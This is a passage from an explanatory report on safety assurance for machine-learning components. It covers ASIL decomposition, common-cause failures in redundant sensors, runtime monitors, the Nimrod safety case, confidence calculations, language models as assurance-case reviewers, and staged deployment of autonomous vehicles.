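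The larger difficulty is that the checker needs the distance to the obstacle. A speed or force check can rely on a simple sensor, but no simple program can confirm from a camera image that no pedestrian is present. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that such vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks. Checking the detector's confidence doesn't solve the problem either, because a missed object may leave no candidate detection and therefore no confidence score to check (*TRIM*, 2026).

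A laser scanner that detects anything solid in the car's path can partly reduce reliance on the learned component, because it doesn't have to recognise pedestrians. It is most useful at low speed, when only the next few metres need to be clear. But it has to ignore rain and exhaust fumes, or the car will keep braking unnecessarily, and it cannot predict that a child on the pavement is about to step out.

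### ASIL decomposition

ISO 26262 gives car makers a formal reason to use these designs. Through ASIL decomposition, developers can divide a safety requirement between two elements and build one or both to a lower level. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the permitted combinations:

| Original requirement | Permitted combinations |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C + A, or B + B |
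| ASIL C | B + A |
| ASIL B | A + A |
| Any ASIL | The same ASIL + QM |

If A to D count as 1 to 4 and QM as 0, the two levels always add up to the original. The last row suits learned components best because the checker takes on the full ASIL and the learned planner needs only ordinary quality management.

According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), decomposition requires that each element be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself and that the two elements be sufficiently independent. A steering limiter can satisfy "never exceed this force" by itself, but a camera system that misses one pedestrian in 500 cannot satisfy "avoid hitting pedestrians" by itself. The camera system therefore doesn't qualify for a lower ASIL, even if another sensor catches every pedestrian it misses.

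Under this rule, BMW's engineers had to develop all three of their redundant sensor channels to the original ASIL, because each channel sometimes missed objects. Werling and colleagues suggest that a revised standard could accept a numerical analysis of how the channels fail together. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) found no method other than decomposition for lowering a learned component's ASIL after the hazard analysis has set it.

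### How shared causes undermine redundancy

Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors and brakes if either one sees a pedestrian. Each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same pedestrian once in a million times. But some misses may have a common cause. Engineers often write the shared fraction as β:

probability that both fail = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

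With p at one in 1,000, even a small β dominates the result:

| Share of failures common to both (β) | Both detectors fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

The detectors don't need to share any parts for this to happen. Suppose they miss pedestrians only in fog, which accounts for 1% of encounters, and each misses one in ten there. Each detector's overall miss rate is still one in 1,000. Even if their misses in fog are independent, both fail in 1% × 10% × 10% of encounters, or one in 10,000.

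Identical copies of a program share its faults, so they can all fail together. *GURU* (2026) reports that such faults are the main common-cause concern in nuclear control systems, and that diverse designs are the established defence. For learned components, *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* recommends using different inputs, models, training data and development teams.

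Diversity cannot remove every shared cause of failure, because all the channels operate in the same environment. For example, Werling and colleagues write that radar and laser scanners (lidar) can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from its background. A fallback can also be defeated by the same cause as the failure it is meant to handle. A slippery road may make a car lose steering control and then keep it from braking in time.

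Low values of β are also hard to demonstrate. A developer would need about 300,000 encounters without a joint failure to show, with 95% confidence, that both detectors fail together less than once in 100,000 encounters.

### BMW's two-out-of-three vote

A car that brakes whenever either of two detectors reports a pedestrian also brakes for the false alarms of both. Werling and colleagues therefore describe a design with three channels, based on camera, radar and lidar, in which the car brakes when at least two channels request it. A single faulty channel then cannot cause a false stop or prevent a necessary one.

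In their example, engineers collect 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, and the channels miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. Because a channel with no misses so far could still fail, they estimate each failure probability as (misses + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2). This gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two channels miss the same pedestrian is:

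p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011, or about 1 in 91,000

Engineers who tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate. Analysing the channels separately therefore reduces the data needed by a factor of about 100.

The reduction in testing grows as the target becomes stricter. In another example, a stationary car partly blocks the lane, and the system must not fail to respond more than once in two million encounters. Showing this by testing the whole system would take two million failure-free trials. By the same formulas, three equally good, independent channels would each need about 2,450 failure-free trials, roughly 800 times fewer.

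These savings depend on the encounters being representative, the voter and brakes working as specified, and, above all, the channels failing independently. Suppose one channel misses 2 pedestrians in 1,000, and a second channel misses a tenth of those for the same reason. The vote then fails at least once in 5,000 encounters, about 18 times as often as estimated. A sample with only three misses in total could not rule this out. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) also finds that the saving shrinks when channels are correlated, and concludes that redundancy does not necessarily solve the testing problem.

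Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first estimate. Their full method analyses each hazardous scenario separately, so each channel's estimated miss rate already includes effects such as the difficulty of detecting stationary objects. Engineers then test which other factors affect the sensors, model the shared ones, and simulate many combinations.

For the partly blocked lane, the simulation produced about 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours. The example's figure for human drivers is 0.15 per million hours across all traffic-jam situations. Speed was the main cause, because at higher speeds the sensors detected the obstacle later and the car needed longer to stop. The engineers therefore limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in neighbouring lanes. Werling and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration, so they are not evidence of how safe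 BMW's product is.

The Personal Pilot combines voting with doer/checker. A main channel drives the car using all the sensors together, and the car switches to a safe fallback path if at least two single-sensor checks find a problem. The checks are simple, but their inputs come from the sensors' perception systems, which are neural networks in the published example.

### Runtime monitors and safe stops

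A runtime monitor checks a component's inputs, outputs or surroundings during operation and starts a safe response if necessary. Dario and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- ODD monitors compare operating conditions with written limits, such as the permitted approach path of a landing aircraft.
- Unfamiliar-input monitors look for inputs unlike the training data, such as unusually bright images.
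- Model-behaviour monitors look for signs of error in the network's internal signals or outputs.

The response to an alarm is often a safe stop. In BMW's example, the car asks the driver to take over and stops in its lane if nobody does. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out a tacit assumption in the standard that a system is safe once it switches off. An automated car has to keep steering and braking until it has stopped, so the equipment it uses to stop must be dependable. Researchers sometimes test the alarm without the response. The evaluation in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), for example, covered two monitors for automated vehicles but not yet the automatic switch to a fallback path.

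Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the consultancy Adelard, wrote a template for arguing that a monitored component is safe. They prepared it for Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, using Adelard's CAE notation. Designers first have to find a region of operation that is both safe and useful, and that they can describe more easily than the network's own task. The argument then needs claims about the learned sensor, the monitors (which the template calls guards) and the recovery action, and a "side claim" that these are sufficient together. For a pedestrian detector, it might look like this:

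| Claim | Example of what to show | Possible reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor performs as stated | Its miss rate in trials and simulation | The trials may not represent real roads |
| The environment guard detects unsuitable conditions | It recognises fog too thick for the ODD | It may take too long |
| The health guard detects when the network is unreliable | It notices when tiny changes to an image alter the result | The network may give the same wrong answer every time |
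| The behaviour guard detects implausible outputs | It notices when a pedestrian vanishes between frames | Wrong outputs can still look plausible |
| The recovery action restores safety | The car stops in time | Frequent unnecessary stops may be dangerous |
| Side claim: the parts are sufficient together | Sensor and guards rarely fail together | Both may find the same situations difficult |

Bloomfield and colleagues call these reasons for doubt defeaters. Developers can respond to them with more evidence, a simpler design or a narrower claim. The template's example has no learned components in the guards, because it requires more confidence in the guards than in the sensor. Avoiding learned components is easy when the guard is a light sensor that stops a drone from flying in the dark, but much harder when the guard has to judge whether a detector has overlooked someone.

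### How many failures do monitors catch?

Dario and colleagues tested all three kinds of monitor on a network that finds runways in images from landing aircraft. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the error rate among the images that the monitors let through.

| Monitor | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected | Errors among accepted images |
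|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model behaviour | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected about 41% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have reduced the accepted errors to about 12%, not much worse than the 10.5% achieved with the monitors. Some of the rejections were still justified, because an ODD monitor should reject an aircraft outside the permitted approach path even if the network is right. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many usable images for safety-critical systems.

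Monitors can do better if developers train them to predict the failure that matters. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that compares a detector's internal signals with those of a large general-purpose vision network. The detector alone found 64.3% of the people in a standard set of photographs. With the monitor set to a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. With three standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, the share found was only about 65%, because a detector can also miss people in familiar-looking images. In rain, snow and fog, the monitor raised the share only from 66.1% to 71.4%.

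A monitor that checks ten images a second and raises false alarms on 5% of them would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour. The car could wait for several warnings in a row before responding, but it would then miss more dangers. When *EvoEye* (2026) required ten consecutive warnings, its own monitor detected only 34.7% of unsafe driving situations. A simpler monitor based on time to collision, limited to 1% false alarms, detected none of the unsafe situations in one scenario and 1.6% in another. In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), existing safety monitors flagged between zero and four of nine unsafe paths planned by a vision-language driving model.

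The best of these results comes from *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), whose monitor caught 29 of 31 perception failures in difficult driving scenarios and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could be from about 79% to 99%. False alarms probably occur in fewer than 3% of ordinary runs, but that could still mean frequent unnecessary stops across a large fleet.

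Even if the monitor's true detection rate is 29 in 31 failures and the car always recovers safely, the rate of dangerous failures falls only about fifteenfold, slightly more than one step on the SIL scale. At a detection rate of 79%, it falls less than fivefold.

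## How can an assessor tell a sound assurance case from a weak one?

The best-known failure of a safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. The aircraft was judged safe in a safety case finished about 18 months before Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. The fire started after the aircraft refuelled in mid-air, and it then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

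Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, calls the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

### What was wrong with the Nimrod safety case?

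An assessor could have found some of the faults by reading the Nimrod safety case closely. In his talk *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that 40% of the risks had not been properly closed off or mitigated, including the fatal one. The case also did not address the lack of fire suppression, although fuel ran close to pipes at 400 degrees.

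An assessor could find other faults only by asking how the case had been produced. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote it, and hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base knew that it existed. The base's engineers dealt with the ageing aircraft and its fuel leaks every day, but nobody had consulted them. The ministry accepted the finished case during a PowerPoint presentation. The case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. An outside reviewer's name on a safety case is therefore weak evidence that the case is sound unless the reviewer examined its substance.

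Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. These cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, described aircraft as designed rather than as they had aged, and were filed away and not used. Auditors checked the process instead of the content. He also warned that a GSN diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because its top goal states the conclusion that the author wants to reach.

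### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that authors would focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued more broadly in 2011 that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. She wanted them to look for ways the system could be unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

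In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson replied that Leveson had pointed out real limitations but had not shown that safety cases don't work. Wilkinson thought she gave too much weight to the Nimrod, and wrote that published data, for example from the North Sea, did not support one of her statements about offshore oil and gas.

The Nimrod accident supports Leveson's account of how a safety case can go wrong, but a single accident cannot show whether safety cases do worse than the alternatives. A developer who instead works through a standard's tables of methods also wants the product to pass. Even so, confirmation bias is a good reason to distrust a case that contains only supporting evidence.

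### What evidence is there that assurance cases work?

There is little direct evidence on whether assurance cases prevent accidents. In 2017 Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill examined the question for NASA by reviewing the literature and interviewing practitioners. Such a study can collect reasons and experience for and against the claimed benefits, but it cannot measure how many accidents were prevented. Offshore accident records cannot isolate the effect of assurance cases either, because equipment, management and inspection changed along with the rules.

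According to *Safety Cases*, better evidence would require researchers to identify the needs that a safety case is meant to meet, explain how the practice meets them, and find workable ways to measure its benefits and costs. For example, they could give several teams the same design with known hazards hidden in it, and ask only some teams to write a safety case. But a short exercise might not reproduce the commercial pressure and long timescales of a real project.

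*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes current practice as mixed, with many more examples of ineffective use than of good practice. An assessor therefore has no reason to trust a system more just because it has an assurance case.

### Defeaters and eliminative argumentation

One response to confirmation bias is to make authors record defeaters, which are reasons a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence might be wrong. In eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University, confidence in a claim grows as its authors identify and eliminate defeaters.

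The GSN standard has a "dialectic" extension for drawing such objections. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes its two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a counter-argument with its own support, while an undercutting defeater adds facts that weaken the argument. Suppose a developer claims, based on a set of test images, that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. Road logs in which it repeatedly misses people carrying umbrellas would rebut the claim. Finding that the test images came from the same streets as the training images would undercut it, because the claim might still be true but the test would no longer be good evidence for it. The author can answer a challenge or mark the challenged part of the argument as defeated, and reviewers can see either response in the diagram.

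Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, explain how eliminative argumentation scores a claim. A claim with five identified defeaters, three of them eliminated, scores 3/5. This does not mean 60% confidence in the claim, because the two remaining defeaters could be trivial or fatal. In the Nimrod's safety case, 60% of the risks had been dealt with properly, and the fire risk was among the other 40%.

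Published cases show how many objections, or defeaters, a serious search can produce. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) lists six arguments with between 45 and 153 defeaters each. The argument for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system has 146 claims and 105 defeaters, nine of them listed as residual. If a case of similar size records no defeaters, its authors probably did not look hard enough. But a long list can also be made up of easy objections that the authors chose because they could answer them.

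### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International combined defeaters with stricter rules for the argument itself in a method called Assurance 2.0. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, list the five kinds of step that it permits. Applied to a pedestrian detector, they might look like this:

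| Step | Example | What the assessor should question |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion: make a claim more specific | "Detects pedestrians reliably" becomes "misses fewer than 1 in 1,000" | Is 1 in 1,000 strict enough for the vehicle? |
| Substitution: replace a claim with an equivalent or more useful one | A claim about real roads becomes a claim about test images | Do the images represent the roads? |
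| Decomposition: divide a claim into parts | Separate claims for day and night | Which of them covers dusk? |
| Calculation: derive a claim from numbers | The miss rates by day and night give an overall rate | Are the shares of day and night driving correct? |
| Evidence incorporation: connect a claim to evidence | A test report supports the night-time miss rate | Did the team test the current version? |

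Authors answer questions like these in side claims, which justify the step from one claim to the next. In the stop-sign example, the team replaced three safety requirements with one average score. A side claim justifying that step would have had to state that any detector with a sufficient score meets all three requirements, which is false.

*A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024) describes three perspectives from which people assess a case under Assurance 2.0. They examine how well the evidence and argument support the claims, search actively for doubts, and consider the risk from unresolved doubts. They aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion. This standard is very demanding for a detector on public roads, where an unfamiliar object or kind of weather can always reveal a new weakness.

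Chen and colleagues, who build on the method, find that it still has trouble with confirmation bias, measuring confidence and handling remaining doubts. It also lacks a standard way to divide up the argument that would let authors check whether they have covered every relevant safety concern.

### What should an independent reviewer do?

The GSN standard uses a review process that Tim Kelly proposed in 2007. Reviewers first work out what the argument is, then check that the author has used the notation correctly, and then check that the author has said enough for others to follow. They criticise the argument and try to defeat it only in the fourth stage.

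Assessors can easily run out of time before that stage. Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control safety case of more than 500 pages that refers to nearly 400 other documents. Assessors who have to find the argument in so much material may comment mainly on its presentation. They also usually know less about the system than its developers, who may leave assumptions unstated because they seem obvious. An assessor can save time by starting with the most severe hazard and following its branch of the argument down to the original test records.

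Haddon-Cave also recommends an article by Kelly on common traps. In one, a single GSN goal states that the developers have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards, but the hazard log it cites shows a more complicated picture. Another is a shortage of people who can challenge a case rather than write one. Reusable argument patterns, such as those in AMLAS, help a reviewer find the parts of an argument, but someone still has to challenge it.

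### How much does a recall of 99.5% prove?

Much of the evidence for a learned component consists of test scores, and each score depends on things that the test itself does not measure. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, deal with this using subjective logic, a way of calculating with uncertain beliefs. It divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. For test results, the usual formulas are:

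belief = successes ÷ (successes + failures + 2)

disbelief = failures ÷ (successes + failures + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (successes + failures + 2)

Suppose a detector finds 39,800 of 40,000 pedestrians, a recall of 99.5%. Someone then checks 1,000 of the test labels and finds three wrong. The developers also say that the images represent real roads, but they provide no measurements to support this claim. The assessor gives the claim a belief of 0.99 and an uncertainty of 0.01.

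Herd and Burton use an operation called trust discounting to combine such opinions. It multiplies the belief and disbelief from the test by the belief in whatever the test depends on, and adds everything lost to the uncertainty:

| Opinion | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall test | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 |
| Labels are correct | 0.9950 | 0.0030 | 0.0020 |
| Images are representative | 0.9900 | 0 | 0.0100 |
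| Recall after discounting for both | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 |

After discounting, the expected recall is the belief plus half the uncertainty, or 0.9801 + 0.0075 = 98.76%. The discounted opinion carries only as much weight as a test of about 131 pedestrians, so the lower end of the 95% interval drops from 99.4% to about 96.3%. If the safety requirement were 98%, the lower end would meet it before discounting but not after.

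Most of this change comes from the assessor's guess about how likely the test images are to be representative. If that probability were 0.9 instead of 0.99, the expected recall would fall to 94.3% and the lower bound to about 81%. Testing another 40,000 similar images would hardly help. The developers should instead compare the test images with a random sample of images from the roads where the car will drive.

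Assessors can handle the wrong labels more simply. If 0.3% of all labels are wrong and every wrong label hides a missed pedestrian, the detector missed 320 of the 40,000 pedestrians, so its recall is 99.2%. This calculation needs no assumption about trust. Assessors have no equally simple way to correct for representativeness.

### Should assessors put a number on confidence?

Subjective logic is one of many methods for calculating confidence in an assurance case. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed such methods and found little evidence that they give trustworthy results. Proponents usually offered an example in which the answer looked plausible, but Graydon and Holloway gave counterexamples in which the answers were implausible.

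This can happen when confidence is averaged. Suppose a case covers ten hazards on an aircraft, with complete confidence that nine are under control and no confidence that the tenth, a fuel fire, is. The average confidence is 90%, even though the aircraft may catch fire. Taking the lowest value instead gives zero, which is much closer to what an assessor needs to know.

Trust discounting has a similar weakness. With the usual settings, an assessor who completely distrusts a test gets an expected recall of 50%, whatever the test found. If a detector found only 30% of pedestrians in a test, distrusting the test would raise the detector's expected recall.

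An assessor who looks only at the expected value of a claim can overlook missing evidence, as a published example by Herd and colleagues shows. They consider a detector for construction signs, with a recall of about 98% when the camera is working within its limits. They have no evidence for the claim about what the car does outside those limits, so they treat it as completely uncertain. Their method still gives the top-level claim an expected value of 98%, the same as for the detector alone. Ordinary probability would have given about 94% if they had assigned the unknown claim a 50% chance. The missing evidence does appear in the method's lower bound, which is 89.6%.

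Newer versions leave similar choices to the user. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), a test of 2,440 cones leaves an uncertainty of only 0.0008, so the researchers add more by hand to allow for unknown flaws in the data. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) includes an operator that reduces uncertainty as independent support grows. Two tests on the same flawed images are not independent, so combining them this way would make the result look more certain than it is.

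The calculations are still useful for comparing how much each doubt matters. In the recall example, they show that having representative test data matters far more than having a larger test. But Herd and Burton acknowledge that researchers have yet to check how well the results reflect real statistical uncertainty. Until they have, an assessor should not accept a system just because its calculated confidence exceeds a threshold.

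### How much work do these calculations take?

Graydon and Holloway also doubted that methods requiring substantial effort at every step would be feasible for large arguments. Diemert and Weber give a first estimate of this effort by modelling an argument as a regular tree and counting the decisions a user must make about each step and each item of evidence. They assume that a decision takes half a minute for a step and five minutes for an item of evidence. In the average case, software supplies default settings for 80% of the steps.

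They compare three methods. The first uses Bayesian networks, which combine probabilities, and the second uses Dempster-Shafer theory, which separates belief from uncertainty. The third is their own method, Certus, in which users choose among verbal levels such as "certain" and write rules for combining them. For an argument of about 350 elements, close to the average of the six published cases, they obtained:

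| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |

Diemert and Weber chose the times by intuition, without timing any users, and call the results rough illustrations. Most of the hours come from judging evidence, at five minutes per judgement, and Dempster-Shafer takes twice as long mainly because it requires two judgements for each item. If a user could make both in five minutes, the Dempster-Shafer total would fall to about 15 hours, and the three methods would take nearly the same time. The worst-case time for Certus appears to be wrong. The paper gives 270 hours, but its formula and stated times give about 94.

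Even 26 hours is short compared with the months it can take to write a large assurance case. If the estimates are roughly right, the effort is manageable, and the stronger objection is that nobody has shown the resulting numbers to be reliable.

### Can language models review assurance cases?

Large language models can read a 500-page case much faster than people. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules, then used the rules to write prompts for four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to review GSN cases from health care, the car industry and computing. The researchers rated the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and sorted the models' strengths and mistakes by topic.

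DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described some real problems, but they sometimes invented things or made comments too general to help a developer. Yu and colleagues conclude that models can assist human reviewers but cannot yet replace them.

Much more capable models have come out since, so these results probably underestimate what current models can do. The ratings also don't show how many serious flaws a model misses, which is what an assessor most needs to know. A better test would use cases with known flaws, including some that show up only in the test records. Even someone who read the Nimrod documents perfectly would have needed a person at the base to report how the aircraft leaked.

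### Questions for a learned component

Before accepting a case for a learned component, an assessor can ask the developer these questions:

| Question | Sign of a weak case |
|---|---|
| Which failure would do the most harm, and what prevents it? | Major and minor hazards get the same attention |
| Who tried to find fault with the system? | Only its developers did, without operators or maintenance staff |
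| Does passing the tests guarantee that the component meets its safety requirements? | The limit applies to a summary score that a dangerous detector could also reach |
| How do you know that the test data represent real use? | The developer asserts it, or compares the data only with the training data |
| How many independent observations are there? | The case counts camera frames instead of pedestrians or signs |
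| For whom, and in what conditions, does the component perform worst? | There are only averages, like the one that hid SMIRK's misses of the construction worker |
| How often do the component and its safeguards fail together? | The calculation assumes independence |
| Which defeaters remain, and why are they acceptable? | The case lists none, or gives only a count |
| What would make you withdraw the claim? | Nothing would, or the evidence comes from an earlier version of the model |

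An assessor who gets weak answers can sometimes still accept the system, with limits on its use. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose advice Haddon-Cave passed on, point out that organisations normally release systems with limitations. If the evidence supports a pedestrian detector by day but not at night, the assessor can accept it for daytime use and specify what the developer must show before the car may drive after dark.

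## How can AI be introduced in stages?

In a staged introduction, the developer widens the system's authority, its conditions of use or the number of units only after the previous stage has produced evidence that meets set criteria. For example, an assessor might accept a vehicle for daytime use only and state what the developer must show before it may drive at night. This caution is needed because any safety assessment made before operation may be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of assessments that were badly wrong.

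### The usual stages

Suppose a company wants driverless forklift trucks in a warehouse where people also walk. It would typically go through five stages:

| Stage | What the software does | What opens the next stage | What forces a retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Records what it would have done while a person drives | It overlooks nobody in an agreed number of encounters | Misses that engineers cannot explain |
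| Advising | Warns the driver about people nearby | Few false alarms, and drivers respond to the correct ones | Drivers ignore the warnings, or stop looking for themselves |
| Acting under supervision | Drives, with an attendant who can stop the truck | Attendants rarely have to prevent harm | Attendants react too late, or the same error keeps returning |
| Acting alone in a narrow operational design domain (ODD) | Drives in two aisles at walking pace during the night shift | An agreed distance without a collision | A serious collision, or driving outside the ODD |
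| Widening | Drives in more aisles, at higher speeds or in larger numbers | The same test, repeated for each addition | The same events, which return the trucks to the last ODD that the evidence supports |

Silent running uses real conditions and adds no risk. To show with 95% confidence that the software overlooks fewer than one person in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. But the software's decisions don't affect the truck at this stage. If it chooses a slightly wrong steering angle, the driver still keeps the truck on course, so nobody sees whether the error would have grown. If the driver brakes where the software would have carried on, engineers have to reconstruct what would probably have happened, as they do when a monitor stops a car.

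The advisory stage adds evidence about how people respond. Salako and Muhammad describe the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, an American field trial of connected-vehicle safety applications that recorded video and took vehicle data ten times a second. Analysts used the recordings to distinguish valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and cases where the system correctly gave no alert. Such a trial cannot show how the software would perform without the driver, who corrects many of its mistakes.

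A good safety record in supervised driving may reflect the attendants' performance more than the software's. If attendants catch 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, software that makes 100 such errors in a million kilometres will cause only one collision. The company therefore has to count the attendants' interventions as well as the collisions. Attendants also lose concentration when nothing happens for hours. Investigators found that the safety driver in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had been distracted by a phone.

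The company can't see how the trucks perform without that help until they drive alone, and at that stage it sees this only in two aisles at night. Widening one condition at a time makes it easier to find the cause if performance gets worse. The company also has to be able to retreat. If it has dismissed its forklift drivers, managers will be reluctant to withdraw the software even when the evidence justifies it. They should therefore agree on the criteria for a retreat before the stage begins, and keep enough drivers to carry it out.

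### How past operation supports the next stage

Aviation offers a precedent for introducing AI in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights, whereas flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. Those tests provide little evidence about safety over the type's whole lifetime. But combined with confidence from careful development, they may be enough to support the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. Six months without a failure then help support the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

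Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how fast such a fleet may grow. They start from P, the assessor's confidence before operation that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. A mishap can be any collision or only a fatal one, as long as the assessor defines it in advance. If the system does have such faults, it fails with some unknown probability q on each trip. After a number of trips without a mishap, the chance of getting through a further number is:

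confidence = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(past + future)] ÷ [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^past]

Since nobody knows q, the method uses the value that gives the lowest confidence. A large q would probably have caused a mishap already, and a tiny q would hardly matter, so the worst value lies in between. For example, an assessor who starts with P at 90% can be at least 94% confident that the system will run without a mishap for five times as many trips as it has completed so far.

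The result depends only on P and on the ratio of future to past operation. The table shows how large P must be.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | P for 90% confidence | P for 95% confidence | P for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

In the last row, past operation adds almost no confidence, so the assessor must have been nearly as confident at the start. Short steps require much less initial confidence.

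A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. With a multiple of 5 and a fixed number of vehicles, two months of safe operation support another ten. If vehicles join at a constant rate, the total distance grows with the square of time, and the period ahead becomes:

time ahead = (√(multiple + 1) − 1) × time so far

One year then supports about 1.45 further years instead of five. Bishop and colleagues give the example of five vehicles that operate safely for 24 months in a restricted environment such as a mine. Their 120 vehicle-months support 600 more, which would last the same five vehicles ten years. If the operator adds ten vehicles a month, the allowance lasts only ten months. Adding three a month for the first year, and ten a month after that, keeps the allowance from falling below about 15 months.

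### Where the method stops working

An assessor might reasonably believe that a simple safety monitor in a mine has no dangerous faults, but could hardly believe the same of a self-driving car in a city. For early road tests, Bishop and colleagues suggest an approximation. Suppose the assessor is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident per 100 million km. Over the first million kilometres, that rate is close enough to zero for the formula to work, and the formula then allows up to three times as much further driving as has already been done, at 90% confidence. The company could run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Those 13 vehicle-months would support 39 more, or a little over four months with nine cars.

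If the assessor is 80% confident that the car is safe, there is still a 20% chance that it is not. Splitting the programme into steps does not make the car safer, but it can let the company discover a problem when it has nine cars on the road rather than 9,000.

The method also assumes that no mishap happens, and a single one reduces the calculated confidence to zero. This is sensible early on but later becomes too strict, because a fleet that meets a target of one accident per 100 million km still has about a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million km. Bishop and colleagues leave the period after a few mishaps to future research.

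### What a software update or a new city does to the claim

An assessor can also make a claim without any prior confidence. Suppose a fleet has driven 11.6 million km without a collision. By the 3/p rule, its collision rate is at most 3 ÷ 11.6, or about 0.26 per million km, at 95% confidence. The next million kilometres therefore carry at most about 0.26 expected collisions, provided the system and the conditions stay the same. At that rate, the chance of at least one collision is 23%. More generally:

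limit on expected collisions = 3 × next distance ÷ collision-free distance so far

If the company wants to drive another 10 million km, the limit rises to 2.6. Prior confidence helps a great deal. If an assessor was 50% confident from the start that the collision rate was negligible, Bishop and colleagues' formula gives at most about a 2.3% chance of a collision in the next million kilometres.

If the company then updates the software, the new version has, strictly speaking, no record. After its first million kilometres without a collision, the limit is 3 expected collisions in the next million, nearly 12 times as high as before the update. A fleet that drives a million kilometres a month would need almost a year to bring the limit back to 0.26, and by then the company would probably have released several more versions.

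Developers therefore try to show that an update is no worse than the version it replaces, for example by running both on recordings of past drives. This argument has to be very strong, because even a 2% chance that the update raises the rate to 10 collisions per million km would add 0.2 expected collisions over the next million km.

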